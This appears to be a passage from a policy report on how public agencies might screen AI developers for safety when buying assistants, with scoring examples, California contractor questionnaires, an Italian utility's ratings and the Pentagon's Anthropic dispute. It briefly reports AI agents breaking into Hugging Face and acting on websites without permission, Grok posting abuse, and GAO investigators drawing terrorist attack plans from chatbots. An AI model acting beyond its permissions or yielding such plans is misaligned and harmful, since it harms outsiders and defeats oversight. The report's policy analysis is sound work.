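A duty to report these events would take much less work than constant reviews, and GSA's clause already requires contractors to report weakened guardrails within seven days. But the duty has the same flaw as attestation, because the agency learns only what the developer notices and chooses to report. Fixed expiry doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, so it and the duty to report work best together. A one-year listing with a duty to report would take about 100 working days over two years, plus a review whenever one of the events occurred.

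Some private certificates already have shorter cycles. Desai describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter, about as often as developers release models. An agency could accept such a certificate as evidence about the product between its own reviews, but the certificate wouldn't show whether the developer still followed its safety framework.

The state agency is making a single purchase, so after it signs the contract, it has no listing that could expire. The contract would have to include the duty to report, a yearly update of the developer's answers, and the agency's right to stay on the old model while officials read those answers.

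## Turning answers into a shortlist: a worked example

The same answers can produce very different shortlists, depending on how officials score them. On public evidence from late 2026, the state agency's rule that only requires documents keeps every large American developer on the shortlist, while its rule against recent incidents removes Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that publish the most about their own failures.

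### Three ways to score

The simplest method is to make every question pass/fail. Suppliers know in advance what they need to qualify, and officials can defend a rejection by pointing to a single answer. But each added question gives a sound supplier another chance to be rejected for a small mistake. Suppose the agency made all 13 of its safety questions pass/fail, and a sound supplier had a 5% chance of failing each one because it misread the question or left out a document. If those mistakes were independent, the supplier would pass all 13 only 51% of the time.

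A weighted score with a cut-off is more lenient. The agency might give 30 points for frameworks, 30 for incident handling and 40 for evaluations, and shortlist every supplier with at least 60. A supplier with one missing document would lose a few points and probably still qualify. A supplier with full marks for frameworks and evaluations but none for incident handling would also qualify, with 70 points. A supplier that earned 55% in every subject would fail.

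Many buyers therefore mix the two methods. MOD Donnington's *IRM20/7547 The Supply of Electrical Consumables and Associated Items* (2021), a UK notice for military vehicle parts, set a 60% cut-off on the questionnaire and also required suppliers to provide all mandatory information and have no mandatory grounds for exclusion. The agency could keep its own 60-point cut-off and also require at least 40% in each subject, which would remove the supplier that scored nothing on incidents.

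### California's questionnaire for builders

Since 1999, California has allowed cities, counties and special districts to require building contractors to qualify before they bid on public works. An agency that does this must use a standard questionnaire, rate contractors on objective criteria and let rejected contractors appeal.

The state's current template, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Public Works Pre-Qualification of Contractors* (2019), starts with 13 pass/fail questions on topics such as licences, insurance and past convictions. Another 21 questions ask how often the contractor has had various kinds of trouble, mostly in the past five years. For each question, officials give one to five points for how culpable the contractor was and one to five for how many incidents it had. They add the two numbers and double the result for the 14 most serious questions. A contractor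 with more than 35 points in total can't bid.

The safety section has three questions, all of which count double. They cover penalties for breaking workplace safety rules, environmental penalties, and periods without insurance for injured workers. Four invented contractors show how the scoring works:

| Contractor's record | Points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One safety penalty for an honest mistake, quickly corrected | (1 + 1) × 2 = 4 | Passes |
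| Five safety penalties for wilful violations | (5 + 5) × 2 = 20 | Passes |
| The same five, plus two environmental penalties for wilful violations | 20 + (5 + 2) × 2 = 34 | Passes |
| One honest mistake on each of nine double-weighted questions | 9 × 4 = 36 | Fails |

The second and third contractors are surely more dangerous than the fourth, but a single total doesn't show this. The template doesn't explain why the limit is 35.

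An older version, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Pre-Qualification of Contractors Seeking to Bid on Public Works Projects*, has separate passing marks, so a long and solvent history can't make up for poor safety. A contractor needs 57 of 76 points for its business history, 38 of 53 for safety and labour law, and 72 of 120 in each of two interviews with past customers. But the safety mark is too low to screen out much. A contractor that gets zero on all three questions about regulators' citations loses 15 points and can still pass with exactly 38 if its other answers are perfect.

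The older version also adjusts for a contractor's size. A contractor with average revenue above $50 million can have three serious safety citations before it loses any points, while a smaller contractor can have only one. The 2019 version drops this adjustment. An AI buyer would need to make some allowance for developers of widely used models, though revenue is a crude measure of use.

California's treatment of unproven claims is inconsistent. Contractors can leave out a safety citation while appealing it, but they must report lawsuits that merely allege a safety violation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Under an AI questionnaire with California's scoring, OpenAI could lose at least four points for that lawsuit before any court had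 ruled.

Agencies can adapt the contractor questionnaire template, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR Shares Questionnaire for Pre-Qualification of Contractors* (2019). Contractors sign the form under penalty of perjury, and the department expects agencies to accept most answers at face value. An AI buyer could borrow the culpability score, which treats an honest mistake that the supplier corrected promptly very differently from a wilful act, but it should be more careful about borrowing the single total.

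A buyer can respond to a poor safety score with extra requirements instead of rejection. The California Department of Water Resources' *Safety Prequalification Questionnaire* (2019) requires contractors that miss certain thresholds to provide full-time safety professionals. The underlying law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Public Contract Code section 10161*, also lets the department refuse a contractor with a "continuing unsatisfactory safety record", but only after a hearing.

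### How many weak suppliers get through

No scoring method separates good suppliers from bad ones perfectly. Suppose ten suppliers apply and three of them have weak safety practices. The agency could use a paper questionnaire that asks only for documents and signatures, or a demanding one that asks for evidence and checks some of it. The error rates here are assumed, because nobody appears to have measured them for AI developers:

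| | No screen | Paper questionnaire | Demanding questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak suppliers caught | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Sound suppliers wrongly rejected | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Suppliers left, on average | 10 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Share of those left that are weak | 30% | 28% | 16% |
| Chance that at least one weak supplier gets through | 100% | 99.9% | 78% |

The demanding questionnaire leaves 1.2 weak suppliers and 6.3 sound ones on average, so it roughly halves the share that are weak. The paper questionnaire leaves 2.7 weak and 6.9 sound, which is barely better than no screen. It still takes every supplier time to complete, and it might make officials more confident than they should be.

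Even the demanding version lets at least one weak supplier through in most purchases. If it catches each of the three independently, it catches them all only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The agency therefore can't treat a place on the shortlist as proof of good practice, and still needs safety terms in the contract.

The results also depend on how common weak practice is. If only one of the ten suppliers were weak, the demanding questionnaire would reject more sound suppliers than weak ones (0.9 versus 0.6 on average). That might be acceptable for an assistant with access to case files, where a bad choice could do a lot of damage, but not for a spelling checker.

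Checking suppliers' answers more thoroughly helps more than raising the pass mark. If outside verification raised the share of weak suppliers caught from 60% to 90% without rejecting any more sound ones, only about 5% of the remaining suppliers would be weak. A higher pass mark would also catch more weak suppliers, but it would reject more sound ones.

### Seven suppliers, six questions

The table shows how the agency's officials might fill in the answers themselves, using only public evidence available on 5 December 2026. It covers five large American developers, the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, and the small software firm from the imagined purchase, which is assumed to have published nothing. Each of the three safety subjects has two questions.

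Much of the evidence comes from three sources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows which developers have a framework with capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers' risk assessments and notes which developers have weakened their promises. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four developers' models. The incidents and METR's other work come from the documents discussed in earlier sections.

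An incident counts as serious here if a model published abuse or acted on outsiders' systems without permission, or if a developer exposed users' private data. This example leaves out harm to users in private conversations because many of those claims are still in court. "Not public" means a desk search found nothing, which is much weaker than evidence that nothing happened.

| Supplier | Published framework? | Weakened a promise in it? | Publishes incidents it finds? | Serious incident in past 24 months? | Risk assessment grade from Future of Life Institute | Published findings by outsiders? |
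| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes: METR | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Yes: its October report | Yes, actions on real websites: its October report | C+ | Yes: METR's reviews of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Yes: METR | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Yes: its list of 19 cases | Yes, Hugging Face break-in: its own account | C+ | Yes: METR and Redwood Research's investigation |
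| Google DeepMind | Yes: METR | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Not public | Not public | C+ | Yes: METR's pilot |
| Meta | Yes: METR | Yes: Future of Life Institute | Not public | Not public | D+ | Yes: METR's pilot |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes: METR | Yes: Stelling and colleagues | Not public | Yes, Grok's antisemitic posts: visible on X | D- | Yes: FAR.AI's test |
| DeepSeek | No: Future of Life Institute | No framework to weaken | Not public | Yes, exposed chat histories: Wiz | F | Yes: CAISI's tests |
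| Small reseller | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not graded | Not public |

The agency could turn this table into a shortlist in several ways. Here are the results of three:

| Rule | Who stays | Who drops out | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents exist: a framework, and a risk assessment graded above F | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, small reseller | Legal capacity and paperwork |
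| Independent evidence exists: an outsider has published findings | Everyone except the reseller | Small reseller | Openness, or being well known enough to test |
| No serious incident in 24 months | Google DeepMind, Meta, small reseller | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek | Good conduct, or incidents that stay private |

### Who drops out, and why

The documents rule fills the agency's five places exactly, with the five large American developers. This result is convenient but is little evidence of safety. xAI qualifies even though the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. DeepSeek drops out because it has no published framework and got an F for risk assessment. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, would drop out for the same reasons.

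If the agency also required a third type of document, published reports of incidents that the developer had found itself, only Anthropic and OpenAI would remain.

The small reseller fails on its own record. If the agency accepts the developer's documents instead, the reseller would pass with a model rented from OpenAI and fail with one from DeepSeek, even though its own practices would be the same.

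The independent evidence rule excludes almost no developers because it only requires outsiders to have published findings, even very bad ones. DeepSeek passes because of tests in which its model did badly. FAR.AI found in July that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's did not, but all four developers pass.

Requiring good findings would be hard because outsiders haven't evaluated every developer on the same questions. FAR.AI's test didn't include Meta, for example, so officials would have to pass or fail Meta without evidence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But the agency can't fairly reject DeepSeek for how open-weight models behave in general.

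The agency could instead require developers to have let outsiders examine their internal practices or models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would pass, and xAI and DeepSeek would fail. This version rewards openness more directly, though it still doesn't show what the outsiders found.

Unpublished government tests would earn no credit under any version. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed. That assessment may have been more serious than many published ones.

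The no-incident rule removes the developers that disclose most. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two in the table that publish reports of incidents they found themselves, and the rule excludes both. Anthropic has more reason to complain than OpenAI, because its exclusion rests on its own report and it called the impact of those incidents minimal. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in before OpenAI linked its agents to it.

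Disclosure isn't the whole explanation, however. xAI and DeepSeek drop out too, and neither volunteered its incident.

Google DeepMind and Meta stay because the desk search found no qualifying incident, but their records may well look cleaner than they are. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D- for current harms, a category that includes major safety incidents as well as test scores. It also reports that Google has been sued over claims that its chatbot encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. If such lawsuits counted, Google would drop out too, leaving Meta and the small reseller.

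A stricter definition of "serious" would instead keep all seven suppliers on the shortlist. If the agency counted only incidents known to have killed or injured someone, none of the four in the table would qualify. The definition therefore affects the shortlist more than any difference officials can observe in the developers' conduct.

The rule has two other odd results. DeepSeek's database exposure happened in January 2025, so it would no longer count in an RFQ issued in February 2027, whether or not DeepSeek had improved. The reseller also stays on the shortlist even if its assistant runs on a model from OpenAI, a company the same rule removed. The agency can fix this second problem by asking about the developer's incidents as well as the bidder's.

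None of the three rules uses the question about weakened promises, because making it pass/fail would leave only DeepSeek and the small reseller, the two suppliers with no published promises to weaken. Every developer in the table that has a framework has weakened it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from promises to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode.

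### How the published rankings compare

The agency could skip the questionnaire and use a ranking that someone else has already made. Two are available, and they agree with each other only in part:

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Rules passed above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 2 of 3 |
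| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 3 of 3 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 3 of 3 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not scored | 1 of 3 |

An agency that required suppliers to pass all three rules would shortlist Google DeepMind and Meta and reject the two developers that lead both rankings.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Its staff collected public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The grades cover much more than documents, but another panel could reasonably have reached different ones.

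Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores don't reflect the newest frameworks.

A developer's promises can differ widely from its practice. An earlier score sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave xAI 23% for governance commitments, ahead of Google DeepMind at 16% and Meta at 15%, partly because xAI got 75% for naming someone responsible for each risk, while Google DeepMind got zero. A year later, the institute's index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. On a companion sheet about identifying risks, also from the Future of Life Institute (2025), Meta came first with 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 28%.

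Timing explains much of the conflict between the 2026 index and the no-incident rule. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic reported its models' unintended actions in October. The companies' grades therefore couldn't reflect these incidents, which would disqualify both companies under the agency's rule.

A cut-off based on the index would also be fragile, and a $7.2 million contract shouldn't depend on a very small difference in score. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, so it would only just pass if the agency required a C, worth 2.0 points. The overall score is the average of six areas, so a drop of 0.07 points in one area would have put Google DeepMind below the cut-off.

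The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and relies mainly on what they choose to publish. xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey, so some of their poor grades may reflect missing answers rather than bad practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Neither ranking covers small resellers, which may be many of the bidders in a government purchase.

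Rankings are still useful for checking answers. If a developer with a D- for risk assessment described its testing as thorough, officials would know to ask for more evidence.

### A mixed rule for the agency

The agency could combine the better parts of these methods. It would require a written testing procedure as a minimum, then score each developer out of six, with up to two points for each of three things:

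- incident reports: two points if the developer publishes incidents it finds
- risk assessment: two points for a grade in the C range or better, one for a D
- outside evidence: two points if the developer let outsiders examine its internal practices or models, one if they could only test it from outside

For the desk exercise, a published framework can stand in for the written procedure. DeepSeek and the small reseller would fall at that minimum, and the others would score as follows:

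| Developer | Incident reports | Risk assessment | Outside evidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With MOD Donnington's 60% cut-off, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would make the shortlist. At 50%, Meta would join them. The order matches the index, partly because the scores use one of its grades.

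This version mostly rewards openness, which is also a weakness. OpenAI gets full marks for a year in which its agents broke into another company. The agency could correct for this by setting a separate minimum score for how a developer handled its incidents. On the earlier five-question test, OpenAI earned six points out of ten for the Hugging Face break-in and two for the German wiki, an average of 40%, so it would pass a minimum of 40% but fail one of 50%.

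The agency couldn't use public evidence to apply that minimum to Google DeepMind or Meta, because it has no comparable incident to score for either company. It would have to ask them directly and could treat a refusal to answer as a fail.

If a developer narrowly fails, the agency could copy California's water department and attach a condition instead of rejecting the bid. The developer might have to pay for an outside evaluator to test the assistant before staff use it and after every major update. A large developer could easily afford that, but for the small software firm, the condition might cost more than the contract was worth. The agency would then have to pay for the evaluator itself or accept that its safety rule favours large suppliers.

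## How suppliers, competition and politics change the result

Suppliers can change their conduct quickly when a buyer rewards them for it, as an Italian power company found with its contractors. But AI buyers have much less power over developers, and officials can often buy AI without a competition. Officials also answer to politicians, who may want to exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to safety.

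### How an Italian utility changed its contractors' conduct

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. After fatal accidents during work on its power grid, it began a new kind of site inspection in October 2007. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, followed the results for almost ten years.

Inspectors marked contractors against a list of 136 safety and quality items, of which about 34 applied on a typical visit. Acea picked the sites at random each week and, to make bribery harder, drew each three-person team at random from about 12 engineers. A contractor's rating was the weighted share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months.

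For the first two months, contractors didn't know that the results would affect their business. On 20 December, Acea announced that it would start choosing winners on a combined score, with 75% for price and 25% for the rating. Overall compliance was 25% before the announcement and rose above 80% before Acea held its first auction under the new rules. It later settled at about 90%.

| Period | Site safety items passed | Average number of bidders | Average winning discount from Acea's maximum price |
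| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | 31% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| After it, before scored auctions | 75% | 11.2 | 19.0% |
| Scored auctions, 2010 to 2011 | 92% | 13.5 | 28.8% |
| Price-only auctions again, with audits | 96% | 12.4 | 28.2% |

Acea didn't pay noticeably more for better work. Discounts at other Italian buyers also grew in the later years, so the ratings can't fully explain the lower prices, but the researchers found no lasting price rise that they could attribute to the ratings. They estimate that winners' profits fell by about 12% per auction, partly because careful but expensive firms could now compete with cheap, careless ones.

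Contractors improved most on the items that carried the most weight, so they were clearly working towards the score. But they weren't only doing that, since blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which had no ratings, didn't improve. The study covers one company, which didn't assign the ratings at random. Still, statistical tests show that compliance first jumped in the month of the announcement, which is hard to explain without the ratings.

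Acea used the combined score for only about a year. Contractors complained, and Acea's own staff disagreed over whether Italian and EU law allowed it, because an award formula was supposed to score the bid, not the bidder. Compliance stayed high after Acea dropped the score, perhaps because it kept auditing and let inspectors suspend work over major problems.

A qualification stage would avoid that legal problem, since questions about the supplier belong there. But it would give developers a weaker incentive to improve, because they gain nothing by exceeding a minimum standard, whereas every extra point helped an Acea contractor win work.

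AI purchasing also lacks most of the conditions that made the ratings work. Acea carried out nearly 9,000 audits of 73 contractors, or about 120 each, while the state agency would read one questionnaire. Acea had about 11 bidders for each contract, so it could do without a few. It was also the largest buyer in its market and awarded about 43 contracts a year, so a contractor that improved could expect a reward soon. Officials also can't observe a training run the way an engineer can see an unsafe trench.

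### What losing a bidder costs

The state agency expects to shortlist at most five suppliers. Suppose each one's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere between $20 and $40 per user per month. In a competitive auction, the winner only has to beat the second-cheapest bidder, so the price ends up close to that bidder's minimum. On average, the agency's 20,000 users would then cost:

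| Bidders | Average price per user per month | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $26.67 | $6.4 million |
| 4 | $28.00 | $6.7 million |
| 3 | $30.00 | $7.2 million |
| 2 | $33.33 | $8.0 million |

Excluding one of five bidders would cost the agency about $320,000 a year, which might be worth paying to avoid a careless developer. Excluding one of three would cost $800,000. These figures use an invented price range, which public list prices would probably narrow, but with other numbers each exclusion would still cost more than the last.

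A screen on developers can also remove several bids at once. If three of five bidders built their products on the same developer's model, one bad answer from that developer could leave the agency with two bids.

There is little direct evidence on how many bidders a qualification stage deters. In 2015, the UK government banned separate qualification stages for contracts below the EU's value thresholds out of concern for small firms. The Procurement Act 2023 keeps a similar ban for most small contracts. It is unclear how many more small firms won work as a result. Contracts as large as the state agency's would be above the limit.

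Ratings based on past conduct could also keep out new firms, which have no record to rate. FREE Policy Briefs (2014) noted that little was known about whether this happens. To address the concern, Acea gave any contractor with fewer than seven recent audits the average rating of the other bidders.

Acea's figures are mildly reassuring about competition. The average number of bidders rose slightly after the announcement. Of 40 contractors in the study's company data that had bid before the announcement, 24 (60%) never bid again. The share was similar in Turin, where another utility ran no such scheme (26 of 45, or 58%). The contractors that left Acea tended to be smaller, with median revenue of €2.5 million against €5.7 million for those that stayed, while those that left in Turin tended to be larger. The ratings may therefore have been harder on small firms, though the samples are too small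 to be sure.

A low rating could hurt these contractors' chances of winning but not exclude them. A buyer worried about competition could similarly award points for safety answers and exclude only the worst cases. It could also give a new developer with no incident history an average score, as Acea did, instead of full marks or none.

### How much leverage a government contract gives

A leading developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in the value of the state agency's contract in about 75 minutes. It wouldn't rebuild its testing programme to win that contract, but it might spend a few days of staff time on a questionnaire.

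The largest buyers have more influence, but less than you would expect from their budgets. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the US Defense Department gave AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year would be 0.2% of the imagined developer's revenue. Anthropic later risked losing the contract rather than drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models.

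Buyers can gain leverage by acting together. If 100 agencies the size of this one used the same questions, their contracts would total $720 million a year, or 1.4% of the imagined developer's revenue. In *Should I Share or Should I Not?*, Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues analyse a stronger version, in which public buyers share their blacklists. Sharing increases the punishment for poor work, because a firm that fails one agency loses access to all of them. It would also make wrongly blacklisting a firm more harmful, which matters when officials can't properly check most safety answers.

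Rejection could harm a developer's dealings with lenders and investors. A bank might ask why a government had rejected the developer, and a developer planning to sell shares might have to explain the rejection to investors. These effects could outweigh the lost contract revenue, but nobody seems to have measured them for safety-based rejections.

### AI that arrives without a competition

Much government AI could bypass a qualification stage. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study with city employees, describes six common steps in a purchase. A full RFP includes all six, but a city skips several when it joins another government's existing contract (a "piggyback" purchase) or when an official buys something cheap enough for a purchasing card.

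Many small purchases can together bypass the screening. A team of 25 at the state agency could buy the $30 assistant for $9,000 a year, which might well be below the limit for a competition. If all 800 such teams did the same, the whole agency would have the assistant and no developer would have answered a safety question. Many procurement codes forbid splitting a purchase to avoid a competition, but 800 managers who decide separately may not think of their purchases as splitting.

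Suppliers can also get into agencies by offering their products for free. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares recent AI offers to federal agencies with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers aren't free. By the time an agency has to pay, its staff may depend on the product and see an RFQ that could exclude its supplier as a threat to their work.

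A new AI model can also reach government as an update to a product that is already approved. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that GPT-5.6 became available for government work in August through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had federal security authorisation. The release came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. A qualification stage that examined OpenAI in 2025 would have missed both the new model and the break-in.

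The UK has a similar gap, since Good Law Project reported at least 280 AI deals made without competition. A buyer could close part of it by requiring developers to answer a few safety questions before the agency uses an AI product, rather than before it buys one. The agency's IT department could refuse to connect any assistant to case files until its developer had answered, whether the assistant cost $7.2 million or nothing. That would cover free trials and purchases made with purchasing cards, but the IT department would also have to notice when a supplier added AI to software already connected.

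### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government excluded a leading AI developer for reasons other than weak safety practices. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about what the military could do with Anthropic's models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the facts unusually well. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

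On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs its product. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

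The government's best argument is that a military that depends on a model needs to know it will work when the military gives a lawful order. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an appeals judge, Gregory Katsas, who found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations.

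Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also argued that the designation was punishment for its public criticism, and that the company could not interfere with Claude once the military was running it.

Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. The court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not add sweeping penalties.

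On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case, under a law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

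The appeals court's reasoning could apply to AI suppliers well beyond Anthropic. The two judges who later formed the majority suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large model is unpredictable, so on that view, whether a supplier is considered a risk depends mostly on whether officials trust it.

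Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken this form in Europe. That is probably true of ordinary purchases, for which EU law lists the grounds for excluding a supplier. But EU defence purchasing has its own rules, which let a buyer exclude a supplier it considers too unreliable to protect national security.

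### The Pentagon's adoption of Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok has had the opposite experience. xAI received its Pentagon contract in July 2025, the same month that Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. In September 2026 the department rolled out a version called Grok for Government, along with a military version of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*.

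The Pentagon removed the developer ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and expanded its use of one ranked near the bottom. But the department wasn't running a safety screen, and it also adopted a model from OpenAI, which ranked second. A military buyer might reasonably care more about unrestricted use than about an index of published practices.

Testing the products would not have clearly separated the companies either. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A pass/fail question about whether a product resists such attempts would have excluded all four companies.

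### Who controls the criteria

Anthropic's restrictions were a safety measure, since the company based them partly on how its models had performed in training and tests. A state agency might give a developer points for such restrictions. Hegseth's instructions of January 2026 would rule that developer out, because they required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

A qualification stage is only as protective as the people who write its questions want it to be. A buyer could ask "Which uses of your model do you prohibit, and why?" to find cautious developers or obedient ones. A new government could therefore reverse which answers count as good without changing the questionnaire.

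The state agency could also end up applying the Pentagon's decision by accident. Anthropic got full marks under the agency's mixed rule, but a routine pass/fail question about federal supply-chain designations would disqualify it before anyone read its safety answers. California's governor has tried to prevent this by ordering a review of new federal designations.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also lead developers that want government work to avoid writing down firm limits on the use of their models. Vaguer limits would make their safety frameworks less useful to every other buyer. Anthropic told the appeals court that its ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but employees of OpenAI and Google, acting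 in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting it.

Procedural rules can limit the abuse of criteria but can't prevent it. If the agency publishes its questions and scoring before it knows who will apply, it can't easily design them to target one company. It should also give written reasons and let a supplier reply before excluding it. These steps would delay the removal of a dangerous developer by days or weeks, which seems acceptable for an AI office assistant. In an emergency, the agency could suspend use of the product under its contract while the supplier prepared its reply.

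### Whether buyers should act as regulators

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks governments are asking too much of procurement. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he objects to what he calls AI "regulation by contract". UK policy sets broad principles for AI, such as fairness and safety, and leaves public buyers to turn them into contract terms, which he thinks they are badly placed to do. In *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, he calls instead for mandatory requirements that protect the public interest and don't rely on standards written by industry.

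An Open Contracting Partnership article (2024) gives three reasons for the same conclusion: buyers lack the technical skill, they lack a regulator's institutional position, and industry can capture them.

The first reason clearly applies to the agency's five officials, none of whom has tested a frontier model. Simple factual questions and published reviews would solve only part of the problem.

The second reason is harder to answer. Unlike a buyer, a regulator can inspect a company that doesn't want to sell to it, and can act to protect people who aren't the company's customers. Procurement law also mostly limits a buyer to questions about the purchase.

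Capture is also a risk, as it is for regulators. Sanchez-Graells warns in *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement* that regulation by contract gives companies a way to shape the rules that bind them. An agency without its own safety standard will probably borrow one, and developers wrote most of the available standards. If the agency's staff already depend on one developer's product, officials may also hesitate to include a question that the developer would fail.

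The main reply is that agencies can set requirements through purchasing sooner than legislatures can through law. The UK ministries planned to go from notice to contract in three months, while Illinois's audits of developers don't begin until 2028. GSA's clause took effect in October 2026 without a new act of Congress. An agency that buys an assistant in early 2027 has to choose a supplier under whatever laws exist then, and it has to decide whether to ask about safety.

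Rules that officials can introduce quickly are also easy to withdraw. The Pentagon suspended its cybersecurity audits four months before the stricter phase was due to start, and Acea gave up its scored auctions after about a year. A developer deciding whether to spend several years improving its safety practices has little reason to count on a reward that may be withdrawn before the next contract.

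Sanchez-Graells's objection is convincing against using procurement as a substitute for regulation, but much weaker against a buyer that asks for proof that developers meet duties the law already imposes. An agency that asks to see the documents SB 53 requires, for example, is applying an existing standard. An agency needs much more skill, and a much better justification, to decide for itself how much risk a developer may take.
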